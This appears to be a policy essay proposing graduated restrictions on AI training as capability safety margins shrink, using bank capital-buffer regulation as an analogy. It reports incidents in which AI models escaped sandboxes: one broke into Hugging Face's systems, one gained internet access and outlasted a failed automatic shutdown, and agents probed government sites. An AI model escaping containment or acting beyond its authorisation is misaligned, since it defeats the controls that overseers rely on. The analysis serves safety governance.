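OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 shows that a developer can restrict part of its work without halting all of it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company acted after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities as a reason. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold and continued with smaller ones to test the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. In its research clusters, it had stopped frontier-model runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it then decided workload by workload what could resume. It gave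 safety and alignment work priority in moving to the more secure systems.

This was a serious response, and OpenAI said it had caused great cost and delays to frontier research. But the company also said it needed a broader approach than its existing Preparedness Framework. It worked out much of its response during the emergency, so outsiders could not have compared what it did with what it had promised.

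With a ladder of restrictions, a firm would decide the main steps in advance. The ladder below is illustrative, and no company has adopted it. It uses the developer from the previous section, whose 5.2× margin covers nine months of growth, including the three months it needs to install safeguards. Which row applies depends on the lower end of the developer's estimated range.

| Margin left | Growth it covers | Larger training runs | Wider internal use | New releases |
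|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5.2× | More than 9 months | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides |
| 3× to 5.2× | 6 to 9 months | Only if the finished model should stay above 3× | Only after a further alignment test | To a limited group first |
| 1.7× to 3× | 3 to 6 months | Only if the finished model should stay above 1.7×, with tests at set stages | No new teams or permissions | Nothing more capable than current products |
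| 1× to 1.7× | Less than 3 months | None | Safety work only | None |
| None, or unknown | None | None | Only with the safeguards that the threshold requires | None without those safeguards |

Once the margin falls to 3×, the developer must also start building the safeguards for the threshold. The 1.7× line is based on the developer's response time. Below that line, less than three months of growth remain, so a developer that kept training could reach the threshold before its safeguards were ready. The line is therefore the natural place for a sharp ban, while the requirements in the rows above it can tighten gradually.

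Copying one detail of the bank rules would be dangerous. The Basel Committee explains that the limit on a payout depends on the bank's ratio before it pays, so a bank just above the buffer can pay a dividend that takes it inside. That does little damage when the dividend is small compared with the buffer, but a single training run can use up several rows of the ladder. If a developer with 4.5× left trains a model with four times the current effective compute, it will finish with about 1.1×. The run starts in the second row, but the finished model would be in the fourth. The developer should therefore apply the restriction to the margin forecast to remain after the run, which in this case would limit the new model to 1.5 times the current effective compute.

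### Why a single line is worse

The actions in most scaling policies are what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, in which the developer will apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain ability. The report also mentions alert thresholds in Google DeepMind's early warning tests, but an alert is only useful if the developer has to act on it.

Policies are often unclear about what happens even when a firm reaches the main threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve policies against 65 criteria from established risk management, and the median score was 18%. The researchers found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision. They recommend that companies build safety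 margins into thresholds, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and commit to a pause if the required protections are not in place.

Such a commitment would be clearer than "may consider", but if it applied only at the threshold, it would leave the developer with a single decision with a lot at stake. If the developer above does nothing until its model reaches the threshold, it must then stop for the three months it takes to install safeguards, and would lose all of a three-month lead over its nearest rival. Its staff will know this when they interpret an ambiguous test result.

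Under the ladder, the same developer starts building safeguards at 3×, and they are ready three months later. Even if effective compute keeps growing at the full rate, the margin has only just reached 1.7× by then, so the developer never has to stop completely. It has to accept some restrictions in the meantime, but its lead doesn't depend on a single test result. If the safeguards take longer than planned, the ban at 1.7× applies.

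A ladder needs finer measurements than a single line. A developer that can only place a model between 2× and 12× from a threshold can't tell which row it belongs in, and a table of precise multiples may hide that. Using the lower end of the range partly solves this, because it puts the model in the third row and gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests. If the estimates remain this rough, though, two steps would be more honest than four: one at which work on safeguards must begin, and one at which training must stop.

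Developers may also settle permanently in the second row, where the restrictions are easy to tolerate. Basel addresses this risk by allowing supervisors to limit how long a bank can stay in its buffer. The 26 banks in the Committee's survey spent a median of 8.5 months there. At ninefold yearly growth, that would use up 4.7× of a 5.2× margin, so an AI developer would need a limit of weeks or a few months, written into the policy in advance.

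### How far a margin is meant to be used

Supervisors want banks to use their buffers in a crisis. Whether AI developers should use their safety margins depends on how many of the supervisors' reasons also apply to AI.

Banks mostly enter their buffers because of losses they did not choose. In the Committee's survey, most of the 26 banks entered them because of events such as weak income, operational problems or higher provisions for bad loans. Banks do choose their borrowers, and American banks that fell below a regulatory line in the financial crisis had been lending faster than their peers beforehand, but banks don't control when recessions happen. An AI developer has more control over its margin because it decides when to train a larger model. Only part of the change in its margin comes from outside events or surprises, such as an ability that nobody forecast or a jailbreak that someone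 else discovers.

Society also gains when a bank uses its buffer in a slump. If every bank protected its capital ratio by refusing loans, sound businesses would fail and the slump would get worse. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably defence against cyberattacks, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. The need for defence is a good argument for giving defenders controlled access to a capable model, but not for a general release or an even larger model. There is also no reason to think that a developer's margin usually runs short when the public most needs the developer to go faster.

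When a bank runs out of buffer, the supervisor can usually contain the damage. Four of the 26 banks went into resolution, the official procedure for winding up or restructuring a failing bank, and the Committee heard of no harm to system-wide lending in any of the cases. A developer low on margin is closer to a dangerous model, much as a bank low on capital is closer to failure. But banking has procedures for handling failure, whereas Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global.

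Finally, a bank can refill its buffer by waiting, as long as it makes a profit and keeps it. A developer that only waits may see its margin shrink as people learn to get more capability out of the models it has already released.

The only part of these reasons that carries over is the need for time after a surprise. When a model turns out to be more capable than expected, its developer needs time to test the result and install protections, and it is much better for the developer to be inside a margin than past a threshold while it does so. It should use the margin for that work and not to gain ground on its rivals.

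### A surprise and a rival's release

The Basel rules make almost the same distinction. Banks should not choose to operate inside the buffer in normal times "simply to compete with other banks and win market share". For an AI developer, the clearest case is a rival's release. Suppose a competitor launches a better model, and the developer responds by bringing forward a training run that will cut its margin from 5× to 2×. The developer's model is no less dangerous than it was before the launch, and its safeguards are no stronger. Only the commercial cost of waiting has changed, and a margin that shrinks for this reason will be smallest when competition is most intense.

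Astra is closer to the legitimate kind of use, because OpenAI responded to evidence about the model by tightening security and holding back its largest run. But a developer can always claim to be surprised, even after a training run that it should have expected to go too far. To prevent this, it should record a forecast before each large run and give it to someone outside the team, such as the board or an external evaluator. If the developer forecast that the model would finish above 3× and it finishes at 2×, the developer was surprised, but if it forecast 2× and went ahead, it chose to use its margin. If several runs finish below their forecasts, the forecasts are too optimistic and the developer needs a larger margin.

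Some rival releases change the risk. A competitor might publish a technique that makes existing models more capable, or release open weights that attackers can combine with other systems. The developer's margin may then have shrunk without any decision of its own, and the developer should move down the ladder and apply the stricter row. A rival's release can justify measuring the margin again, but not skipping a restriction.

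The developer should move back up the ladder only when its new safeguards have passed their tests. Expecting them to be ready in a few weeks does not justify starting the larger run now. Similarly, the Basel Committee does not accept a bank's forecast of recovery as grounds for generous payouts from a depleted buffer, because depositors would bear the risk that the forecast was wrong. People outside the company would bear the risk that a developer's safeguards were late.

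## The extra margin firms hold by choice

Most banks choose to hold more capital than the rules require, which keeps them out of their required buffers. The capital they hold above all minimums and required buffers is called the management buffer, or capital headroom. *The Usability of Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply Shocks at SMEs* (Berrospide, Gupta and Seay, 2024) gives the example of a bank with a capital ratio of 12%. The minimum takes up 4.5 percentage points and the required buffers another 5.5, which leaves 2 points that the bank can lose before any restriction applies.

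An AI developer has a management buffer if it stays further from a capability threshold than any rule requires. No regulator has yet set a minimum margin, so almost all the safety margin that developers now keep is voluntary. Banks have held voluntary margins for decades, and their experience gives some idea of how long such margins last under pressure.

### Why banks keep headroom

A bank that enters its required buffer has to limit dividends and bonuses, and investors may react badly. Berrospide and colleagues studied 42 dividend cuts by banks since 1990 and found that the bank's shares fell by an average of 2.3% in the three days around a cut, after adjusting for wider market movements. The average fall was 2.9% for the 28 cuts during the 2007–08 financial crisis, and almost as large when a rating agency downgraded a bank during the crisis. These figures probably overstate the cost of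 the restriction itself, because investors also learn from a dividend cut that the bank is in trouble.

Even headroom that no rule protects can be expensive to use. In *Usability of Bank Capital Buffers*, Abad and Garcia Pascual (2023) modelled 71 listed banks in 23 countries to find which would gain from using capital to support new lending. To gain, a bank needed enough headroom to stay out of its required buffer and enough profit to rebuild the capital in a reasonable time. The new loans also had to earn enough to make up for the capital shortfall, which would depress the share price until the bank had rebuilt its capital.

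| Share of banks, by market value, that pass | Using capital worth 2.5% of risk-weighted assets | Using 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Enough headroom | 54% | 70% |
| Able to rebuild in time | 65% | 95% |
| Worthwhile for shareholders | 21% | 21% |
| All of these | 3.3% | 5.9% |

The model's shareholder test is demanding because it requires a return on equity of at least twice the cost of equity. More banks would pass a lower threshold, but the basic problem would remain. Investors expect a bank to return to its usual capital ratio, so they expect it to rebuild any headroom it uses at the expense of future dividends.

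Banks also worry about their supervisor. In March 2020 the European Central Bank (ECB) allowed the banks it supervises to operate temporarily below part of their required capital. Berrospide and colleagues cite a report that only nine of 115 banks did so, possibly because the others did not know how soon they would have to rebuild their capital. Abad and Garcia Pascual count nine banks below the relevant line in early 2021, but six had been below it a year earlier, so the ECB's permission may have had even less effect than the total suggests.

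A bank that goes first may suffer most, since investors can single it out. The trade magazine IFR reported in 2021 that a third of respondents in a survey of 60 banks mentioned the risk of stigma.

### Lending during the pandemic

If banks are afraid to enter their buffers, those with little headroom are likely to cut lending sooner in a slump. Economists could test this during the pandemic.

Berrospide and colleagues used confidential records of loans of $1 million or more from 16 large American banks. They classed a bank as having little headroom if it began the pandemic at or below the median of 2.14% of risk-weighted assets. To separate a bank's reluctance to lend from a firm's reluctance to borrow, they compared small private firms of similar size in the same industry and county. Nearly all of these firms had only one bank. Banks with little headroom cut the growth of their credit to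 small firms by 10.3 percentage points a year more than the other banks, and their small borrowers were 11.1 points more likely to leave the data.

The same banks left their large public clients alone and made cuts where it was easiest. Where a firm's credit line expired at the peak of the pandemic, the gap in credit growth was about 34 points. Banks and firms had usually agreed the expiry dates years earlier, so a sudden fall in demand for credit probably doesn't explain the gap.

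The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The banks with little headroom were mostly the largest and most complex, and with only 16 banks it is hard to separate the effect of headroom from that of bank size, even with statistical controls. The Basel Committee, citing a 2021 version of the study, gives much smaller gaps of 1.4 and 4.6 points.

Evidence from the euro area supports this. The Basel Committee describes a study by Couaillier and co-authors in which the quarter of banks with the least headroom reduced their supply of credit to companies by about 3.5 percentage points relative to the rest. In a related ECB analysis, the gap was 3.2 points, about a quarter of average credit growth at the time. Companies that had relied on these banks for at least 25% of their borrowing had 2.5% less credit in total than other companies, so other lenders did not fully replace the lost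 credit.

Two other studies found little or no link between spare capital and lending. *COVID-19 as a stress test* (Duncan and colleagues, 2022) concludes that American banks entered the pandemic with plenty of capital and kept lending through its early stages. Across a broad set of these banks, capital buffers at the end of 2019 had no statistically significant link with lending in 2020. The Basel Committee studied up to 152 banks in 20 jurisdictions from 2017 to mid-2021. An extra percentage point of headroom went with about 0.2 points more loan growth, but when the analysts controlled for features such as a bank's size and profitability, the sample shrank to 126 banks and the link was no longer significant.

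The studies don't necessarily contradict each other. The Basel Committee used each bank's total lending at six-month intervals, and a brief cut that fell mainly on small firms could easily disappear in such totals. The loan-level studies are better at detecting such a cut. But none of the studies shows what banks would do in a long slump, because governments supported borrowers heavily. As the ECB (2020) pointed out during the pandemic, other policies had prevented or delayed losses, and many banks may not have needed their buffers.

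Bank supervisors see this reluctance as a problem, but in AI it would mostly be welcome. A restricted band is meant to encourage caution, such as postponing a large training run to stay clear of it.

But the banks protected their most valuable clients and dropped the borrowers who were easiest to lose. A developer short of margin might likewise protect its largest training run and cut computing power for safety research or outside testing, which would not increase the margin. Because a developer left to choose will make the cuts that hurt it least, restrictions have to specify the activities that use up the margin.

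### Guidance that banks treat as binding

The ECB also gives each bank "Pillar 2 guidance", an extra amount of capital that supervisors ask it to hold on top of its requirements (ECB, *Capital*, 2021). A bank that falls below this amount faces no automatic restrictions.

Banks seem to take it seriously anyway. *What are banks' actual capital targets?* (Couaillier, 2023) examines the targets that 70 euro-area banks announced to investors between 2014 and 2021. If banks were willing to use their required buffers, a higher buffer should raise their targets by less than an equal rise in the minimum. Couaillier found no significant difference between the two effects, though this does not prove that they are equal. The Basel Committee summarises another study, of 39 large euro-area banks, which found that targets responded more strongly to buffers than to other requirements. It also summarises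 an earlier version of Couaillier's study, which found that banks with higher guidance had higher targets.

If AI developers behaved like this, a regulator could influence their margins before it had a formal rule. The EU's AI Office could, for example, publish the range of margins it would normally consider appropriate under the Code of Practice. However, the ECB also sets binding requirements for each bank and can enforce them. Guidance from a body without such powers would probably have much less influence.

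Raising a requirement can also lead firms to keep less margin of their own. Couaillier found that banks raised their targets by less than their requirements rose. Juselius, Ponte Marques and Tarashev (2025), in *Banks’ regulatory risk tolerance*, followed 17 American and 17 euro-area banks through 34 quarters before the financial crisis and 34 quarters after it. The banks aimed for about 2 percentage points less headroom in the later period, after Basel III had raised requirements. Their capital ratios rose, but by 25% less than if they had kept aiming for the same headroom. Headroom tended to fall more at banks whose requirements had risen more.

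Juselius and colleagues think this was largely deliberate, because holding more capital had become expensive and a small breach had become less serious. Before the crisis, a bank just below the line had broken a minimum and could in principle lose its licence, whereas under Basel III it would only have entered a buffer. Banks can therefore avoid using their buffers in a slump and still plan for less headroom in normal times.

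Suppose an AI developer voluntarily keeps a margin of 5.2× below a threshold, and a regulator then requires a buffer covering the last 3×. If the developer kept its full 5.2× margin below the buffer, it would be 15.6× from the threshold. But it might instead stay where it is, 1.7× from the edge of the buffer. The rule would still help, because the developer could no longer use the last 3× without facing restrictions, but the regulator would be wrong to assume that the whole buffer had been added to the existing margin.

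### Voluntary margins in good times

Ideally, firms would build up margins when business is good without being forced to. Ayuso, Pérez and Saurina (2004), in *Are capital buffers pro-cyclical?*, looked for this behaviour at Spanish banks between 1986 and 2000, a period that covers a complete business cycle. In comments on the study, the economist George Sheldon notes that the researchers would have found such behaviour encouraging, because it could soften the effect of capital rules on the cycle.

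They found the opposite. After allowing for other influences, one extra percentage point of economic growth might reduce banks' surplus capital by 17%, so a bank with a surplus of 3 points would then have about 2.5. The relationship was stronger in upturns than in downturns.

Jokipii and Milne (2008), in *The cyclical behaviour of European bank capital buffers*, found a more mixed picture between 1997 and 2004. In good times, surplus capital fell at banks in the 15 countries in the European Union before its 2004 enlargement, but rose at banks in the countries that were joining. Large banks, commercial banks and savings banks followed the first pattern, while smaller banks and co-operative banks followed the second. In Couaillier's more recent data on announced targets, banks aimed for more capital when the economic outlook worsened, probably to reassure investors, which resembles the first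 pattern.

In a boom, loans may grow faster than capital, shrinking headroom unless someone acts to maintain it. These studies therefore do not show that bankers decided to take more risk in good times. An AI developer's margin can shrink in the same way if it trains each new model on its usual schedule while progress speeds up. Bankers might also argue that they need less headroom in good times because fewer loans go bad, but a developer in a race cannot make a similar argument, because faster progress increases the margin it needs.

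The small and co-operative banks show that voluntary margins don't always shrink in good times. But the leading AI developers have little in common with co-operative banks, so it would be unwise to rely on them to maintain their margins in those conditions.

### Stigma and honest measurement

Investors generally penalise a bank for having little headroom. In the Basel Committee's data, banks with more headroom paid less for equity, and insurance against their default was cheaper, although investors may have been reacting to banks' general weakness rather than to their low headroom. AI investors and customers may instead reward a developer for using up its margin, because it may then have a better model to sell. Any stigma attached to using the margin would have to come mainly from regulators, the public, and the employees and job candidates whose influence Amodei describes.

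Where stigma does exist, it can protect a margin, because a developer that would be embarrassed to report entering its buffer has a reason to stay well away from it. But the developer can also avoid embarrassment by testing less thoroughly or by choosing the most favourable reading of an unclear result.

There are hints of this in banking. When a bank expects loans to go bad, it has to set money aside, which reduces its capital. The Basel Committee found that, after the pandemic began, banks with lower capital ratios set aside less relative to their loans. It suggests that these banks may have been more hesitant to recognise losses because they worried about their ratios. The same worry could distort an AI developer's measurements more, because the developer has much more freedom in deciding how hard to look for a dangerous ability than accounting rules give bank managers in recognising losses.

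One way to reduce stigma is to report the margin confidentially. The ECB did this with its guidance, which banks did not have to disclose, but investors knew the figure existed and tried to guess it. GlobalCapital's opinion article *Pillar 2* argued that banks should end the guessing by publishing the number, as UniCredit and KBC had done.

Publication would help in AI too, because outsiders could see whether a developer's margin was shrinking and employees could compare its decisions with its promises. But a current estimate would also show rivals how far the developer's unreleased model had advanced, and they might speed up if it was further ahead than they had thought. Publication would also give the developer a reason to avoid finding a bad number, especially one that would hurt it badly.

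The best arrangement is probably to publish the rule and keep the latest measurement confidential for a while. A developer would publish the size of its margin, how it is calculated, and the restrictions that apply as it shrinks. It would report each new estimate promptly to a regulator and to outside evaluators with enough access to check it. After a fixed delay, perhaps six months, it would publish every occasion when it had entered its buffer. Without a fixed delay, it could choose to reveal only the occasions it had handled well. If people outside the company needed to protect themselves at once, for example by fixing vulnerable software, the developer would warn them immediately.

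The regulator should also say in advance how it will respond. The ECB's offer in 2020 shows that firms may make little use of permission when they don't know what will follow. A developer that promptly reports an entry should face only the restrictions in its policy, while one that hides an entry should face a much larger penalty. Stigma doesn't always keep companies quiet, however. OpenAI, for example, disclosed its doubts about Astra before releasing the model.

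### Early-warning levels inside AI companies

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, and the earlier thresholds that Anthropic may add for automated AI research, resemble a bank's capital target. In each case, managers choose the level themselves and leave a margin before the actual limit.

Banks act on their targets. Couaillier found that they close about two-thirds of the gap between their actual and target ratios by changing their capital and the rest by adjusting their assets, and that they move faster when below target than when above it. During the pandemic, banks that had started below their own targets lent significantly less than others. A level a firm chooses for itself can therefore affect expensive decisions.

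But banks have reasons to act that an AI developer may lack. They announce their targets to investors, who notice a miss, and a supervisor enforces a requirement set below the target. An AI developer's warning level often comes before a threshold that the developer wrote and can rewrite. If crossing that threshold has no definite consequence, the developer has little reason to stay far from it, and reaching the warning level may only prompt a meeting. European enforcement has begun to change this, but so far it does not require a margin.

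Warning levels at AI companies will therefore probably behave like management buffers only where an outside authority enforces the limit beyond them. Even then, the Spanish evidence suggests the levels could weaken during a race. A developer could check by recording its margin before and after each large training run, and how close its nearest rival was at the time. If the margin is regularly smaller when the rival is close, the developer is setting it in response to competition.

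## Automatic and discretionary triggers

Graduated restrictions have no effect without triggers, the measured events or judgements that require a developer to move from one level to the next. An automatic trigger applies a restriction as soon as a measurement crosses a set threshold, while a discretionary trigger depends on someone reviewing the evidence and deciding. American bank supervisors relied mainly on discretion until 1991, when Congress gave them a set of automatic triggers after an expensive failure.

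### Rules and judgement

An automatic trigger fixes the response before anyone knows how burdensome it will be. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why this matters in 1977 with the example of a flood plain. A government doesn't want anyone to build houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the sensible thing to do. People expect this, so they build. The announcement fails because the government is still free to do what looks best later.

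A developer that promises to stop training at a certain margin has the same problem. By the time its model reaches that margin, the developer has already paid for most of the run, and a rival may be about to launch. Continuing for a few more weeks may look better than stopping. If staff expect the developer to break its promise, they have less reason to build the safeguards early.

A rule also makes it easier for one person to call a halt. A safety officer applying a rule only has to show that a measurement has crossed a threshold, which outsiders can also check. If the decision rests on judgement, the officer has to argue that colleagues may have built something dangerous, and may turn out to be wrong.

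However, a rule responds only to what it was written to measure. If the measure is poor, the rule will stop harmless work and let dangerous work through. People can also learn to stay just within it. A good supervisor or safety officer can act on a worrying pattern before any single number has moved. This is a serious argument for discretion in AI, where tests go out of date quickly and a new model may have a dangerous ability that nobody planned to test for.

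### The savings and loan crisis

American savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took short-term deposits and made long-term home loans at fixed interest rates. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old loans. Many soon owed more than their assets were worth.

The federal supervisor could have closed the insolvent thrifts, but in 1983 that would have cost roughly $25 billion, and the fund that insured their deposits held about $6 billion. The supervisor had already cut the minimum capital requirement from 5% to 3% and allowed accounting methods that made thrifts look healthier. This kind of leniency, called forbearance, had some logic, because interest rates might fall, and some thrifts did recover when rates fell. But the owners of an insolvent thrift had no equity left to lose, which gave them a strong incentive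 to take large risks with insured deposits, and many did.

More than 1,000 thrifts failed between 1986 and 1995. Economists at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) later put the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Delay, fraud and a property slump all raised the cost, and delay gave the other two more time to do damage.

### Prompt Corrective Action

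Congress responded in 1991 with a system called Prompt Corrective Action, which sorts banks into five categories by their capital and attaches consequences to each. The table gives the current thresholds but omits one capital ratio. A bank must meet every ratio to qualify for one of the top two categories, and failing a single ratio puts it in a lower one.

| Category | Total capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
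|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore its capital; limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Supervisor must impose further measures, such as a forced sale of shares or the removal of managers |
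| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | | | Supervisor must normally put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days |

Supervisors still have some discretion, mostly to be stricter. If they find that a bank is operating unsafely, they can treat it as though it were one category lower, but never one higher. They cannot treat it as though it were in the bottom category on those grounds.

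As an exception to the bottom row, the supervisor can try something other than closing the bank if the FDIC agrees and the supervisor documents why the alternative would work better. That decision expires after 90 days unless the two agencies make it again. A bank that is still critically undercapitalised after about a year can stay open only if it has positive net worth, is following its plan and is improving, and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable. Under Prompt Corrective Action, a supervisor therefore cannot be lenient at this stage by doing nothing, as was possible during the savings and loan crisis.

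### The line at 10%

In 2005, far more American banks reported total capital just above 10%, the top line in the table, than just below it. A bank that falls below that line loses its "well capitalised" status, and may then have to pay more for deposit insurance and find it harder to raise deposits or expand. The bunching shows that a clear threshold changes behaviour even when the first consequence is mild. However, these banks may not all have been equally safe, since a bank can also reach 10% by adjusting what it reports.

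During the financial crisis a few years later, banks that fell below the line cut their lending relative to banks that stayed above it. The rule probably caused only part of the cut. These banks had heavy losses after their earlier rapid lending, so many would have had to shrink anyway.

Models would probably also cluster just below an AI threshold with similar consequences. That would do little harm if the line sat well inside the safety margin and the tests were accurate. It would be dangerous if the line were the capability threshold itself, because a test that slightly understated a model's ability could then miss that the model had crossed it.

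### Why capital is a late signal

Prompt Corrective Action depends on a bank's capital, which tends to fall late. A bank may grow too fast, lend carelessly or depend on unstable funding for years before its borrowers default and its capital falls. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has pointed this out since the 1990s.

In 2011 the GAO reviewed how the system had performed in the financial crisis. Every bank that failed after low capital triggered the system's restrictions caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never faced the restrictions. Many banks were past saving by the time their capital fell below the thresholds. The GAO found that measures of earnings and liquidity helped predict failure, and recommended that regulators consider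 triggers based on measures other than capital. It also found that supervisors had often noticed problems early and had the discretion to act, but had not used it consistently.

The automatic trigger went off too late, and people with the discretion to act sooner often did not, which is a problem for both sides of the argument. Early warnings are useful only if somebody is required to respond to them.

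Capability evaluations can also be late, because they can miss abilities that a model already has. A developer can observe other signs before a capability test gives a clear result. These might include unusually fast progress in training, a backlog of unresolved security problems or a rise in successful jailbreaks, though none of them proves that a model is dangerous.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and invested much of the new money in long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. Accounting rules let the bank leave most of these losses out of its capital as long as it planned to keep the bonds until they matured. At the end of 2022 its parent company reported a common equity ratio of about 12%, nearly twice what a bank needs to count as well capitalised. But its unrecorded losses were almost as large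 as its equity. The bank's reported capital therefore did not trigger Prompt Corrective Action. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

In a review of its own supervision published that April, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was or done enough to make it fix the problems they found. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for its peers. It had breached its own interest rate risk limits on and off since 2017. Supervisors criticised its liquidity management in late 2021 and its governance in May 2022, then lowered its management rating that summer. They were still preparing an informal enforcement agreement when the bank collapsed.

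Staff told the review that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher burden of proof before reaching a conclusion. In practice, they had to justify acting but not waiting. Supervisors were trying to be thorough and fair, but that takes months, and the bank lost a quarter of its deposits in a day.

A simple automatic trigger might have helped. The supervisors already knew how fast the bank was growing, how many findings were open and how often it had breached its own limits. A rule that stopped further growth after, say, a year of repeated breaches would have applied well before 2022. It would also have stopped growth at some banks that were in no danger, so supervisors would have needed a quick way to lift the restriction.

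### Anthropic's two kinds of trigger

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it put stronger safeguards in place, although it had not determined that the model had crossed the relevant threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It did so because, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out. It described the step as precautionary and provisional.

The condition "we cannot rule it out" works better with imprecise tests than "we have confirmed it", because an inconclusive test is enough to bring in the safeguards and the developer gains nothing from an unclear result. But Anthropic's decision to apply the safeguards was fairly easy commercially, since they were ready and the model went on sale the same day. It therefore gives little evidence of what Anthropic would have done if applying them had meant a three-month delay.

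Anthropic has had more trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. It has been revising its triggers for autonomous abilities since October 2024, when it stopped treating a model's ability to act and replicate on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, having concluded that the ability did not need them at the level it first chose. Reaching that level became what Anthropic calls a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation. In March 2025 the company split its separate threshold for AI research in two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up progress.

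Besides testing whether models could replace the company's researchers, the present version tests whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also find it plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling. Each of these comparisons takes judgement, because nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI.

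Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026, describing the changes as mostly clarifications, and again in July. The July revision addressed a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but the overall pace stays the same because progress from other sources has slowed. For example, effective compute might grow ninefold a year with AI tools but only threefold without them. The tools would then have doubled the pace, since threefold annual growth takes two years to reach ninefold. But if ninefold was already the normal rate, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it thinks the trend would be more likely to continue than to accelerate.

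This is reasonable for sizing a safety margin, because the margin depends on how fast models are actually improving. But half of the company's progress in this example would come from AI tools, and the pace could jump if the other sources of progress recovered. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The threshold could also be a late signal, like bank capital. If the pace doubled from ninefold to 81-fold a year and the company took six months to confirm it, effective compute would have grown ninefold in the meantime, more than the whole 5.2× margin in the earlier example. Anthropic has partly allowed for this, since it can act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. But an expectation is easier to dispute, especially when acting on it would be expensive.

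### OpenAI's pauses

The model whose escape prompted OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test in July. OpenAI also slowed down because Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

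OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay to Astra, according to an official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company's two-week pause in reinforcement learning ended before its hold on the largest planned run did. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on August 28, after the company had put new security requirements in place. Four days later, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

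OpenAI had made real changes by then. In its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But OpenAI had also set the new requirements, decided that it met them and chosen when to restart. Under its framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

The next pause came within weeks. On September 20 a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to prevent it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

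OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, its second pause in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). TechSpot reports that work would resume after OpenAI confirmed that its fixes worked and did more adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to break the defences. OpenAI would not resume training the model involved, but would start a new run with better alignment methods. During the pause, OpenAI also held back a newer version called GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

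### What the pauses cost

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research and gave one figure, an August estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a model rather than training it). A rival that skipped this monitoring could therefore do about a fifth more inference with the same computing power. This overhead continues after a pause ends, so it may matter more in a long race than two lost weeks.

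The company has also said that its pause in training and evaluation set it back competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), which covers its later proposal for limits on every developer. The company did not say by how much. For a developer with a three-month lead, a complete two-week stop would use up about 15% of the lead, and an 11-day stop about 12%. Neither OpenAI pause stopped all work, so the real loss may have been smaller, though the hold on the largest run would add to it.

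### Rewriting the framework

OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) calls the company's main security document. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

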